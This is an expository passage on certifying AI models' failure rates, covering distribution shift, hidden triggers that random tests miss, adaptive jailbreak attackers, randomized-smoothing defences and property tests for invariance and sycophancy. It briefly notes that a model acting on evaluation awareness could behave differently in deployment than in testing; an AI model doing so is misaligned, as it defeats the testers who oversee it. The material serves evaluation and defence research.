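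If deployment can produce requests that the test could not, B is infinite. The tester can then use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. If that distance is 1%, the failure rate can rise by at most 1 percentage point, for example from 0.3% to 1.3%. This bound covers completely new requests, but it can certify a rate below 0.1% only if the two distributions are almost the same.

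Both bounds also require the system to stay the same. When Vishwarupe and colleagues gave leading models the same instructions for making answers easier to check, one model's checkability score rose to the maximum and another's did not change. A tester who measures the effect of new instructions on one model therefore can't assume that they will have the same effect on another.

### Several known environments

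Often the developer knows which environments the assistant will work in and wants a failure rate for each. Wu and colleagues ask how many tests it takes to estimate the rates in k known environments, each with its own distribution of inputs, so that with probability 1 − alpha every estimate is within epsilon of the true rate.

Estimating a model's failure rate in each of k environments to within epsilon generally takes a number of tests of order k/epsilon², about the same as testing each environment separately. The proof uses environments that each contain a single request. A coin toss for each environment decides whether the model fails on that request with probability ½ + 2 epsilon or ½ − 2 epsilon. Telling these two cases apart takes a number of tests of order 1/epsilon², and tests in one environment give no information about another. Estimating only the highest of the k failure rates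 is no easier, because any environment could be the worst.

When environments overlap, one test can count towards several of them. The tester draws inputs x₁, …, xₙ from a single shared distribution q and uses the weights from importance sampling to estimate the failure rate in each environment i:

(1/n) × Σ [pᵢ(xⱼ)/q(xⱼ)] × (1 if the model failed on xⱼ, 0 if not).

Large weights make these estimates erratic. The chi-squared divergence measures how large the weights tend to be:

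χ²(pᵢ, q) = Σ pᵢ(x)²/q(x) − 1.

It is zero when pᵢ and q are the same. The chi-squared radius, V, is the smallest value that the tester can achieve for the largest of the k divergences by choosing q well. It works like the radius of a circle drawn around the environments, with the best q at the centre. Wu and colleagues prove that a number of tests of order

(1 + V) × ln(k/alpha) / epsilon²

is enough for all k estimates at once. Since a single heavily weighted failure could ruin a plain average, their method divides the tests into batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages.

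For example, suppose 100 hospitals will use the assistant and no two ever send the same request. The best q then gives each hospital an equal share of the tests. Each request is 100 times as likely at its own hospital as in q, so V is 99 and the factor 1 + V is 100. The shared test therefore needs no fewer tests than testing each hospital separately.

Now suppose that 90% of each hospital's requests come from a common pool and 10% are specific to that hospital. The best q draws about 47% of the tests from the common pool and divides the rest equally among the hospitals' own requests. In each hospital's estimate, a failure on a common request gets a weight of 1.9, a failure on one of that hospital's own requests gets 19, and a failure on another hospital's own request gets zero. The factor 1 + V is (0.9 + 0.1 × √100)², or 3.61. Apart from the logarithm, estimating the failure rates at all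 100 hospitals therefore takes less than four times as many tests as estimating the rate at one.

The formula allows for failure rates near 50%, which are the hardest to measure. To certify that failures are rare, the tester can draw requests from another distribution that Wu and colleagues use, in which each request's probability is proportional to the highest probability that any hospital gives it. These highest probabilities add up to 10.9 (0.9 + 100 × 0.1), so no request is more than 10.9 times as likely at any hospital as in the test. By the density-ratio bound, if the failure rate in the test is below 1%/10.9, or about 0.09%, it is below 1% at every hospital.

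| | No shared requests | 90% shared requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + V | 100 | 3.61 |
| Clean tests to certify a rate below 1% at all 100 hospitals | 29,900 | 3,264 |

The 3,264 tests include only about 30 of each hospital's own requests. That is enough because these requests make up a tenth of the hospital's traffic, so they can raise its overall failure rate to 1% only if the assistant fails on 10% of them. Thirty tests would probably reveal a failure rate that high.

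There can even be infinitely many environments. Suppose the user of the folder agent from earlier sends either a patient or a hurried message at each of 50 steps, and each message is hurried independently with the same unknown probability. Every value of that probability from 0 to 1 is then a separate environment. Wu and colleagues show that for such sequences, the number of runs needed to estimate every failure rate grows roughly with the square root of the sequence's length. For 50 messages, the highest probabilities that any environment gives to each possible sequence add up to about 9.5, so about 2,860 runs without a failure certify a failure rate below 1% whatever the probability of a hurried message. The certificate doesn't cover users who become more hurried when the agent is slow, because their messages are no longer independent.

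This theory assumes the tester knows every environment's distribution, which nobody does for ordinary traffic. For the hospitals, knowing the 90% and 10% shares and being able to sample from each pool is enough.

V can also overstate the difficulty. Suppose one hospital sends a certain kind of request once in 10,000 times, but that kind has a probability of one in a trillion under q. These requests alone add 10,000 to the chi-squared divergence, yet they can change the hospital's failure rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so the tester can safely ignore them. For this reason, Wu and colleagues' proof that the number of tests must grow with V covers only weights that are not too extreme, and they leave open whether a better measure exists. They also show that the logarithm of k is sometimes unavoidable, by constructing families of any size with V at most 1 that still need on the order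 of ln(k)/epsilon² tests.

### Triggers that random tests miss

If the tester doesn't know how deployment will differ from the test, a trigger that appears in a share r_test of test inputs and a share r_dep of deployment inputs can make the error very large. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow and whose buyer lives where it snows all the time.

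Imagine two such cars that drive identically on clear roads. In snow, one drives safely and the other always crashes. Let L be the loss gap, which is how much worse the second car does on average in snow than on clear roads. Here L is 1, because the second car always fails in snow and never fails on clear roads. The two cars' failure rates in use therefore differ by r_dep × L.

The chance that n randomly chosen test drives include no snow is (1 − r_test)ⁿ. When that happens, the results are the same for both cars, so the tester has to give both the same estimate. No single number can be close to both true rates. Its distances from them add up to at least r_dep × L, so the average error over the two cars is at least half of that. For at least one of the cars, then,

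expected error ≥ (r_dep × L / 2) × (1 − r_test)ⁿ.

The paper proves the same result with a 4 in place of the 2, because its more general argument loses a factor of two.

Suppose one test drive in 10,000 is in snow, the tester makes 1,000 drives, and half of the buyer's drives are in snow. The test has a 90% chance of including no snow. The paper's version of the bound gives an expected error of at least 0.11, and the direct argument gives 0.23. Yet 1,000 drives without a failure correctly certify a failure rate below 0.3% on the test distribution, because the dangerous car fails on only 0.01% of drives there. It fails on 50% of the buyer's drives.

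More random drives would eventually expose the problem. After 29,956 drives, the tester has a 95% chance of having encountered snow at least once. Guaranteeing the buyer a failure rate below 1% takes far more drives, because snow is 5,000 times as common in use as in the test. The tester must show that the failure rate in the test is below two in a million, which takes about 1.5 million drives without a failure. A tester who knew about the snow could make half the test drives in snow and would need only 299 failure-free drives in total.

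This gap can arise without the model trying to deceive anyone, though evaluation awareness could create the same gap if a model acted on it. The theorem describes the worst case, and according to the paper, typical trained models may not contain such triggers.

The result also depends on the tester drawing inputs at random. For testers who choose their queries, perhaps in response to earlier answers, the paper uses a different construction. It scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so that each one has the same small chance r of containing it. However cleverly the tester chooses, each new query finds the trigger with probability r. But a user's input also contains it with probability r on average, so the trigger is no more common in use than in testing. The lower bound on the error shrinks to

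(r × L / 4) × (1 − n × r).

With r at 0.0001 and 1,000 queries, this is about 0.00002, roughly 5,000 times smaller than the bound for random tests. According to the paper, its information-theoretic argument cannot produce a large gap between test and use when testers choose their own queries. To produce one, the paper's construction has to give users a cryptographic secret that the tester lacks.

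### Users who search for failures

A user who wants the assistant to fail can try one request after another and keep whatever works. The distribution of this user's requests depends on the model's answers, so the developer cannot specify it before the test, and there is no useful bound on the density ratio. Once the user finds a request that works, they may send only that request, even if it had a probability of one in a billion in the test.

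An attacker benefits when failures are concentrated on a few requests, and a certificate does not show whether they are. If an assistant always fails on 0.2% of requests and never on the rest, an attacker drawing requests at random needs about 500 attempts on average to find one that fails, and can then reuse it or post it online for others. If every request instead has a 0.2% chance of failing each time it is sent, nothing the attacker learns from earlier attempts makes the next one more likely to succeed.

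A tester can still certify an assistant against a particular attacking program, even one that adapts its messages, by counting each complete campaign as one trial. But the certificate does not cover programs that nobody has written yet. A certificate against a fixed list of attacks covers even less, because it excludes attackers who modify the attacks that failed.

Angell and colleagues found that small changes can matter a great deal, even rewordings that were not meant as attacks. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) cites experiments in which manipulating a model over several turns of conversation raised attackers' success rates by up to 32 percentage points.

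Researchers working on image classifiers met this problem earlier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) recounts that many proposed defences withstood the attacks of the day, but stronger attackers later broke most of them. The paper's method changes the classifier so that sampling can rule out a whole set of attacks at once, including ones nobody has thought of.

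### Randomized smoothing

An attacker can often make an image classifier mistake a cat for a lorry by changing the pixels too slightly for a human to notice. Randomized smoothing wraps the classifier in a system that makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that the original classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed system returns the same label for every image within a distance

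R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve's area to its left. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Since p_B cannot exceed 1 − p_A, the tester can use the simpler formula R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), and needs to estimate only p_A.

Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, and sampling shows that at least 90% of noisy copies get the label "cat". Then R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. Changing one pixel by 64% of its range, or 1,000 pixels by about 2% each, would reach that limit. No attack within it can change the label.

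This is another argument about distribution shift. The noisy copies of the original image are the test distribution, and the noisy copies of the attacked image are the deployment distribution. The tester doesn't know which way the attacker will move the image, but does know that the two distributions are bell curves with centres at most a certain distance apart. They overlap so much that the share of "cat" labels can fall only so far. In the worst case, an attack of size d lowers it to

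Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

For an attack of size 0.5 in the example, that share is 61%, so "cat" still wins the vote. The share reaches 50% exactly when d equals R. The proof assumes nothing about the original classifier, so it works for a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues show that no larger radius is possible without such an assumption.

Certifying a large radius takes many samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can certify a radius of 2.46σ at 99.9% confidence. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 3.81σ. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

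On ImageNet, their best system for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a certificate for that radius. At a radius of 3, these figures fell to 44% and 12%, because the extra noise needed to protect a larger radius makes images harder to recognise. The 49% rate accounts for any change an attacker might make within the radius, but it applies only if the original images come from the same distribution as the test images.

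The certificate covers the smoothed system, not the classifier inside it, so the developer has to deploy the smoothed system. In use, that system takes a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the input and declines to answer if the vote is too close. An attacker who stays just inside the radius may be able to make it decline often without changing the winning label.

### From images to text

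Smoothing extends most directly to models that take images as well as text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies such models against attacks hidden in the image, but not against changes to the text. It also describes taking tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input as impractical for large models, and examines how much the certificate shrinks with fewer samples.

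Tokens can't be changed by small amounts as pixel values can, so researchers use other kinds of noise for text. *CertMoE* (2026) hides a fixed share of the tokens at random and measures the radius as the number of tokens an attacker may replace. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) hides or replaces each token independently and combines this with noise on other kinds of input.

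Suppose the system makes many copies of a request, hides each token in each copy independently with probability m, and refuses the request if the assistant refuses most of the copies. An attacker who replaces d tokens can affect only the copies where at least one replacement is visible. The share of such copies is 1 − mᵈ, so the share of refusals can fall by at most that much.

If 688 hidden-token copies of a harmful request all get a refusal, the tester can say with 99.9% confidence that at least 99% of all such copies would. When m, the share of tokens hidden, is 90%, replacing six tokens can lower this figure by at most 47 percentage points, so most copies would still get a refusal. Replacing seven could lower it by 52 points, which could remove the majority even if every possible copy of the original request got a refusal, so more sampling would not help. With m at 50%, the test can't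 certify refusal after even one token is replaced. But an assistant that reliably refuses a dangerous request when it sees only a tenth of the words will probably refuse many harmless requests too.

Edits to a text can also insert or delete tokens. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses an edit-distance certificate that covers these changes as well as replacements, with random deletion as the noise. But a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning, which puts it far outside any radius of a few tokens. *CluCERT* (2025) criticises earlier text certificates as ineffective against such attacks, and tries to improve on them by filtering the input and computing the radius on what remains. A small distance between two images is a reasonable proxy for whether they look the same to a person, but nobody has an equally good measure of whether two texts ask for the same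 thing.

Some defences use the same voting but don't have the same guarantee. SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and goes with the majority of the responses. Its certificate, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states formally, assumes that an attack always fails when at least k characters of the attacker's added text are changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but did not stop working. For one model and attack, their fitted curve levels off at a success rate of 1.3%, or 4.3% with a different way of changing the characters.

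They therefore assume only that an attack rarely works after k changes. In their example, an attack succeeds at most 5% of the time after six changes, and the system votes on ten copies. Each copy then resists the attack at least 93% of the time, and the formula puts the chance that the vote stops the attack above 99.9%. But they estimate the 5% as an average over many attacks, while the formula needs it to hold for each one. If one attack in 20 always survives the changes and the others never do, the average is still 5%, but voting on any number of copies will never stop the one that survives, which is the one an adaptive attacker will look for.

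*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second stage that repairs the damaged copies, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing, before the assistant sees them. Its theorem guarantees that a vote on ten copies stops an attack at least 95% of the time, provided that each copy gets a refusal at least 89% of the time. The refusal rate depends on the attack, so a tester can check this condition only for known attacks. Lin and colleagues report that the defence also holds up against adaptive attacks, which is encouraging, but the theorem does not extend that result to attackers they did not try. They also mention erase-and-check, which covers every attack up to a certain strength but tends to refuse harmless requests.

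## Testing whether a model is close to having a property

A failure rate comes from judging answers one at a time, but some rules concern how a model's answers relate to each other. Suppose an assistant tells a supporter of rent control that the policy works and an opponent that it does not. A judge who sees only one of these answers may find nothing wrong with it. A judge who compares the two can see that the assistant is telling users what they want to hear.

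Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how few queries a tester needs to check rules of this kind. Its theorems are about functions, which always give the same output for the same input, so a tester who applies them to a language model must allow for randomness in the model's outputs.

### Distance and testers

The distance between two functions f and g is the share of inputs on which they differ. If some inputs are more likely than others, it is

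Pr(f(x) ≠ g(x)), with x drawn from a named distribution.

A property is a set of functions, and a function's distance to the property is its distance to the nearest member of that set. For example, the postal tariff should never charge less for a heavier parcel. If its six prices, from the lightest parcel to the heaviest, are £1, £2, £3, £9, £4 and £5, changing the £9 to £4 repairs it. This changes one of the six prices, so the tariff's distance to the property is one sixth.

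A property tester has a tolerance, epsilon, and an error probability, alpha. With probability at least 1 − alpha, it must accept any given function that has the property, and reject any given function that is more than epsilon away from every function that has it. *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* (Rubinfeld and Sudan, 1996) first formulated the idea, weighting all inputs equally. *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, 1998) extended it to any distribution of inputs, and to testers that receive random examples instead of choosing their own queries.

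The definition doesn't say what the test must do with functions that lack the property but are within epsilon of it. An accepted function is therefore probably not far from having the property, but it may still have exceptions. Goldreich and colleagues point out that this can be good enough for an engineering design, because a flawed design that passes will be easy to fix later. This is less reassuring for an assistant, because its developer cannot correct its answers one by one. If there are 10⁸⁰ possible requests and all count equally, a tolerance of 0.01 allows 10⁷⁸ exceptions.

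A tester with one-sided error never rejects a function that has the property. It rejects only after finding a violation that anyone can check, such as two parcels with their prices in the wrong order. A tester with two-sided error can wrongly accept or wrongly reject. Only two-sided testers are practical for a property such as "refuses at most half of all requests", because no small set of answers can prove that a model breaks the limit.

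A standard tester may also reject a function with a single exception, which makes it less useful for real models, since none is perfect. Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld (2004), in *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation*, defined tolerant testers, which must accept functions within a smaller distance epsilon₁ of the property and reject those beyond a larger distance epsilon₂. Ron (2025), in *Let's Try to Be More Tolerant*, explains that this is essentially the same task as estimating a function's distance from the property, because a tester that can do one can do the other with little extra work.

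### The linearity test

Around 1990, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld devised a test for linearity that became the model for the field. It applies to a function f that turns a string of d bits into a single bit. Strings are added position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0, so 1100 + 1010 = 0110. The function is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every x and y. There are 2ᵈ linear functions, one for each set of positions in the string. Each function outputs 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s in its set of positions, and 0 otherwise.

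Each run of the test has three steps:

1. Draw two strings, x and y, independently and uniformly at random.
2. Query f(x), f(y) and f(x + y).
3. Reject f if f(x) + f(y) differs from f(x + y).

A linear function always passes the linearity test, so the test can err only by passing a function that isn't linear. Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues proved in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* that any other function fails a run of the test with probability at least equal to its distance from the nearest linear function.

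Their proof starts by replacing the output 0 with +1 and the output 1 with −1. Call the new function F. A run passes when F(x)F(y)F(x + y) is 1 and fails when it is −1, so the average of this product is 1 − 2 × (chance of rejection). Next, for each linear function, let c be the share of inputs on which f agrees with it minus the share on which f disagrees. This equals 1 − 2 × (distance from f to that linear function). Fourier analysis gives two facts about the 2ᵈ values of c: their squares add up to 1, and their cubes add up to the average of F(x)F(y)F(x + y). Therefore

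1 − 2 × (chance of rejection) = Σ c³ ≤ (largest c) × Σ c² = largest c.

The largest c belongs to the nearest linear function, so the right-hand side is 1 − 2 × (distance to the nearest linear function). Rearranging shows that the chance of rejection is at least this distance.

With a tolerance of 0.01, each run therefore rejects an unacceptable function at least 1% of the time. As in the zero-failure bound, 299 runs without a rejection are enough for an alpha of 5%, and they use 897 queries.

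A sharper bound cuts this number by two thirds. Suppose f differs from the nearest linear function on a share e of inputs. A run fails if exactly one of the strings x, y and x + y is an input where they differ. Each string is uniformly random and any two are independent, so the chance of this is at least 3e − 6e². For e = 0.01 that is 2.94%, and Bellare and colleagues' results imply that any function further from linear is at least this likely to fail a run. So 101 runs, or 303 queries, are enough.

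The number of queries doesn't depend on d. A tester could instead query the d strings that contain a single 1, work out the only linear function that fits those outputs, and compare it with f on 299 random strings. That would take d + 299 queries, or 10,299 for strings of 10,000 bits. Bun (2022) notes in *BLR Test, Influence* that proving f is exactly linear would take all 2ᵈ queries, because f could differ from a linear function on just one string.

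For other functions, the chance of rejection may not match the distance so closely. *Lecture 12* (Rubinfeld and Rawangwong, 2026) describes an example by Don Coppersmith that uses whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, where the number of hours is divisible by 3. The output is 1, 0 or −1 when the input leaves a remainder of 1, 0 or 2 after division by 3. The sum rule fails only when both inputs leave a remainder of 1 or both leave a remainder of 2, so a run rejects this function with probability 2/9, although its distance from the nearest linear function is 2/3. A tester who used the rate of violations as an estimate of the distance would underestimate it by a factor of three. Each new rule therefore needs its own proof of how violations relate to distance.

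### How three answers can say something about every input

The linearity test works because the rule connects each input to all the others. If f is linear, then f(x) = f(y) + f(x + y) for every y, so each y gives an independent way to calculate f(x). Wu's *Probabilistically checkable proofs (II)* uses this in a second proof, which defines g(x) as the most common value of f(y) + f(x + y) over all y. Let r be the probability that one run of the test rejects f.

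For every x, including those where f itself is wrong, at least a share 1 − 2r of the votes go to the winner. Now take any two strings x and z, and pick y at random. The following three statements each hold with probability at least 1 − 2r:

- f(y) + f(x + y) = g(x)
- f(y) + f(z + y) = g(z)
- f(x + y) + f(z + y) = g(x + z)

If r is below 1/6, there must be some y for which all three hold. When we add them up, each value of f on the left appears twice and cancels, since 1 + 1 = 0, which leaves g(x) + g(z) = g(x + z). So g is exactly linear, and f differs from it on at most a fraction 2r of inputs. Rubinfeld and Sudan call a rule like this a robust characterization, meaning that a function that obeys the rule in most cases must be close to one that obeys it in all cases.

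The same votes can be used to correct errors in the function, which is called self-correction. Suppose f differs from a linear function g on 1% of strings, and a user wants the correct value at some x. The system picks a random y and calculates f(y) + f(x + y). With probability at least 98%, neither query hits an error, so the sum is g(x). The most common result from nine random choices of y, which take 18 queries, is wrong less than one time in a million.

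Self-correction protects every input, even one that an attacker has chosen because f gets it wrong. Each query is a uniformly random string whatever x is, so a trigger hidden in x never reaches f. For this reason, some proposals for repairing models with hidden triggers use the same idea. As with randomized smoothing, the guarantee covers only the system with the voting built in. It also depends on the rule that lets the answer on x be computed from answers on random strings. An assistant's answer to a request is not the sum of its answers to two random strings, and nobody knows a similar way to reconstruct it.

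### Properties that cost more

Testing monotonicity, the property that the postal tariff should have, also means comparing pairs of outputs, but choosing the pairs at random works poorly. Suppose a tariff covers a million weights and the prices of each neighbouring pair have been swapped, so that they run 2, 1, 4, 3 and so on. Half of the prices must change to repair the tariff, but a random pair of weights reveals a violation only if it is one of the swapped pairs, and the chance of that is about one in a million.

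A better test picks a weight at random, looks up its price, and then searches the tariff for that price by repeatedly halving the range. In a correct tariff with no repeated prices, this search always ends at the chosen weight. If the tariff's distance to monotonicity is more than 1%, each search has at least a 1% chance of failing, so 299 successful searches in a row show with 95% confidence that the distance is at most 1%. For a tariff with a million weights, those searches take about 6,000 look-ups in total.

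The number of queries needed grows faster when the input has many parts. A filter that blocks or allows requests based on d yes-or-no warning signs is monotone if adding a warning sign never changes its verdict from "block" to "allow". The best tester known for monotonicity needs on the order of √d queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^1/2 queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that no tester can do much better, even one that chooses each query based on earlier answers.

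Their proof builds good and bad filters that are very hard to tell apart. It divides the possible inputs into a huge number of small regions. A good filter gives all inputs in the same region the same verdict. In a bad filter, the verdict within a region can depend on a secret sign, and adding that sign can turn "block" into "allow". To distinguish them, the tester must query two inputs in the same region that differ in the secret sign. But changing many more than √d signs at once almost always leads out of the region, so each query can test only a small share of the d candidate signs. In an earlier version of this construction, a tester could find out which signs were safe to change and then change many more of them at a time. Chen, Chen and colleagues prevented this by nesting regions over many levels.

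Lipschitz continuity limits how fast a function's output can change. A risk score has this property if changing one detail of a case by one step never moves the score by more than a fixed amount. For d details with k possible levels each, *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (2012) gives a tester that needs on the order of d × log(k)/epsilon queries. *Property Testing on Product Distributions* (2014) shows that this dependence on d and k is the best possible. Doubling the number of details therefore doubles the number of queries needed.

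Allowing for a few exceptions can require far more queries, though the linearity test still works fairly well. A function at distance 0.005, half the tolerance, passes all 101 runs less than a quarter of the time, but the tester can instead count the failures. When the distance e is small, the failure rate lies between 3e − 6e² and 3e − 2e², a range narrow enough to estimate e from the count.

The search test for tariffs shows how this can go wrong. If a single parcel in the middle has the highest price, every search for a heavier parcel's price turns the wrong way at the first step. Half of the searches then fail, although correcting that one price would repair the tariff. For the filter with d warning signs, Ron cites a proof that tolerant testers that fix their queries in advance need exponentially many queries in a power of d, while standard testers need about √d. *Tolerant Versus Intolerant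 Testing for Boolean Properties* (Fischer and Fortnow, 2006) constructs properties that a standard tester can check with a constant number of queries but no tolerant tester can.

### When nobody knows the input distribution

Most of these query counts apply when every input is equally likely. Real inputs are not, so a filter could be close to monotone when all inputs count equally but far from monotone on the inputs users send. In distribution-free testing, the tester can draw samples from the real distribution and query any input, but has no other information about the distribution.

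For monotonicity, this makes the amount of testing needed grow exponentially with d. Suppose the real inputs form a billion scattered pairs. In each pair, the second input has all the warning signs of the first and many more, but the filter blocks the first and allows the second. The filter's distance from monotone is one half, the maximum possible. The tester would need tens of thousands of samples to have a good chance of drawing both members of at least one pair, and it cannot easily guess one member from the other.

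The tester can't avoid the problem by first checking that the inputs are uniform, because that check also takes exponentially many samples. Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Testing*, propose testers that may abstain. When the inputs follow the assumed distribution, such a tester must give a verdict. When they do not, it may abstain, but it still must not give a wrong verdict except with a small probability. The table compares the number of queries for four kinds of filter, leaving out logarithms and the effect of epsilon:

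| The filter blocks a request when... | Assumed distribution | Tester may abstain | Any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of certain conditions hold | Does not grow with d | Does not grow with d | About d^(1/3) |
| the first matching rule in a list says so | Does not grow with d | Does not grow with d | Between d^(1/2) and d^(11/12) |
| a weighted total of signs passes a threshold | Does not grow with d | At most about d^(2/3) | About d |
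| the signs satisfy any monotone rule | About d^(1/2) | Exponential in a power of d between d^(1/4) and d^(1/2) | Exponential in d |

The figures for monotone rules apply to testers that fix their queries before seeing any answers. Distribution-free testing is sometimes feasible. *Tight Bounds for the Distribution-Free Testing of Monotone Conjunctions* (2015) established the d^(1/3) growth in the first row, and for a million signs d^(1/3) is only 100. Abstaining removes even that growth for the first two kinds of filter. For monotone rules, however, just detecting that the inputs are not as assumed can take exponentially many queries.

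Some knowledge of the distribution can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose an input has d details that vary independently, each with k possible levels. *Property Testing on Product Distributions* gives a tester for monotonicity and Lipschitz continuity that needs 100 × d × log(k)/epsilon queries, where epsilon is the tolerance. The tester does not need to know how likely each level is. For 100 yes-or-no details and a tolerance of 0.01, it needs a million queries. But the details of real requests are rarely independent. For example, a user who mentions being a nurse is more likely to ask about doses.

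For linear functions, self-correction avoids the problem with few queries. After f passes the ordinary test, the tester draws x from the real distribution and y uniformly, and checks again whether f(x) = f(y) + f(x + y). For any x, the right-hand side is the correct value at least 98% of the time. If f is wrong on at least 1% of real inputs, each check therefore fails with probability at least 0.98%, and 305 checks are enough for an alpha of 5%. The whole procedure takes 1,218 queries and works for any distribution that the tester can sample.

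### Invariance and matched pairs

The rules about relations that matter most for alignment are usually invariances, which require the answer to stay the same when some detail changes. For example, an assistant's answer to a factual question should not depend on the opinion the user expresses. Its advice on negotiating a salary should not depend on whether the user's name suggests a man or a woman. Its decision to refuse should not depend on the wording of the request.

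To test for an invariance, the tester writes each request in two versions that differ only in the detail. Suppose there are N pairs, all 2N inputs are equally likely, and the assistant treats the two versions differently in V of the pairs. An invariant function must give both versions the same answer, so it has to differ from the assistant on at least one input in each of the V pairs, and changing one is enough. The distance to the nearest invariant function is therefore

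V/(2N) = half the rate of violating pairs.

To certify a distance below 0.01, the tester must show that fewer than 2% of pairs are violations. That takes 149 random pairs without a violation, or 298 queries. Because the relation between distance and violation rate is exact, tolerant testing takes little extra work. If 10 of 1,000 random pairs are violations, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the violation rate is 1.69%, so the distance is below 0.85%. The tester only needs to check whether the two answers in a pair are the same, not which answer is right, and a simple program can do this for multiple-choice questions.

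Each request may have many wordings. If the tester draws two of them independently at random, the distance to invariance is between half the violation rate and the full rate. For example, suppose an assistant refuses 20 of 25 equally likely wordings and answers the other five. Two random wordings get different treatment 32% of the time, which is the violation rate. Changing the five answers to refusals would make the assistant consistent, so the distance is 20%.

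Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can multiply a tiny chance of a harmful answer and still leave it small. A matched-pair test with one answer per version would almost certainly miss such a change, because the model would nearly always refuse both versions.

The distance can be misleading when one version is rarer than the other, because the smallest change that makes the model invariant alters only the answer to the rarer version in each violating pair. Suppose only 1% of users state an opinion, and the assistant always changes its answer to agree with them. Its distance to an invariant function is at most 0.01, so a tester with that tolerance may accept it. The rate of violating pairs is 100%, which describes this assistant much better, so an auditor should report that rate alongside any distance.

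Random variation causes the opposite error. An assistant that recommends approval for 80% of loan applications at random, whatever the applicant's name, gives different answers to 32% of matched pairs. Larsen's repeated runs of the same prompts showed that this effect can be large in practice. The tester therefore needs to know how often two answers to the same version differ. If the assistant approves an application with probability a under one name and b under the other, then

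(disagreement between versions) − (average disagreement within a version) = (a − b)².

If the model approves one version 90% of the time and the other 70% of the time, its answers to the two versions disagree 34% of the time, while repeated answers to a single version disagree 30% of the time on average. The excess of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 gap in approval rates. Averaging this excess over many applications also detects gaps that favour different names in different cases, which would cancel out in a comparison of overall approval rates.

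Someone must also decide which details should not affect the answer. The right dose of a drug may depend on the patient's sex or on whether they are pregnant, so two inputs that differ in one of these may have different correct answers.

### Where the approach runs out

An assistant that gives bomb-making instructions to everyone, whatever their name, opinions or wording, is perfectly invariant. Invariance testing only detects unequal treatment, so the tester also needs a certificate for the failure rate to judge whether the treatment everyone receives is good.

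Invariance is also a much weaker rule than linearity. In the linearity test, each input takes part in a vast number of checks, so an error on one input affects the votes on all the others. Invariance connects only the two inputs in a matched pair, so if the assistant behaves inconsistently on one pair in a million, testing the other pairs won't reveal it. The rule also doesn't show which of two different answers to correct. If a request has many wordings, a system could give its most common answer to all of them. That would make it consistent, but the answer could still be unsafe.

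Many alignment rules, such as "Never give dangerous instructions", apply to each answer separately, so a good answer to one request does not imply a good answer to the next. The nearest function that obeys such a rule differs from the assistant exactly where the assistant fails. The distance to the property is therefore the failure rate, and property testing becomes ordinary sampling.

Free text makes the definitions hard to apply. Two answers with different words may give the same advice, so a judge has to decide whether they match. Small differences can add up, so the judge may find that answer A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. The assistant's answers then don't fall into clear groups, and there is no unique majority answer to compare them with. For Lipschitz continuity, the tester would also need a measure of how far apart two requests are in meaning, and researchers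 have not agreed on one.

If the distance counts all strings equally, an assistant could break a rule on every request that makes sense and still be extremely close to obeying it, because nearly all strings are gibberish. The distance therefore has to use a realistic distribution of requests. Nobody can write down the probabilities of such a distribution, so the efficient testers for uniform inputs seldom apply. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) begins to study testers that read a network's weights instead, though so far only for simple networks and properties.

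## Whether a certificate covers a changed model

A certificate describes one fixed model, but developers keep changing their models after testing them. They compress the models, give them new tools, and fine-tune them (train them further on a fairly small set of examples).

A developer who wants to keep an old certificate can ask whether the new version behaves like the old one on a named distribution of inputs, and a tester with access to both versions can check by comparing their outputs. If the change is a new tool, such as the ability to send email, the old tests contain no emails to compare, so the tester needs new tests. Predicting whether a certified property will survive a future update is much harder, because the updated model does not exist yet.

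### Auditing for a shift in behaviour

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) considers a regulator who has approved a model and wants to know whether its behaviour has changed since. The test needs only black-box access to both versions and a behaviour score, which rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. Each version has a distribution of scores over random prompts. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions is at most a tolerance, epsilon.

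As in the sequential tests described earlier, the tester starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis:

1. Send the next prompt to both versions and score the answers. Call the old version's score b and the new version's score b′.
2. Multiply the money by [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^epsilon, where φ is a small neural network that turns a score into a number between −½ and ½.
3. If the money has reached 1/alpha dollars, report a change and stop.
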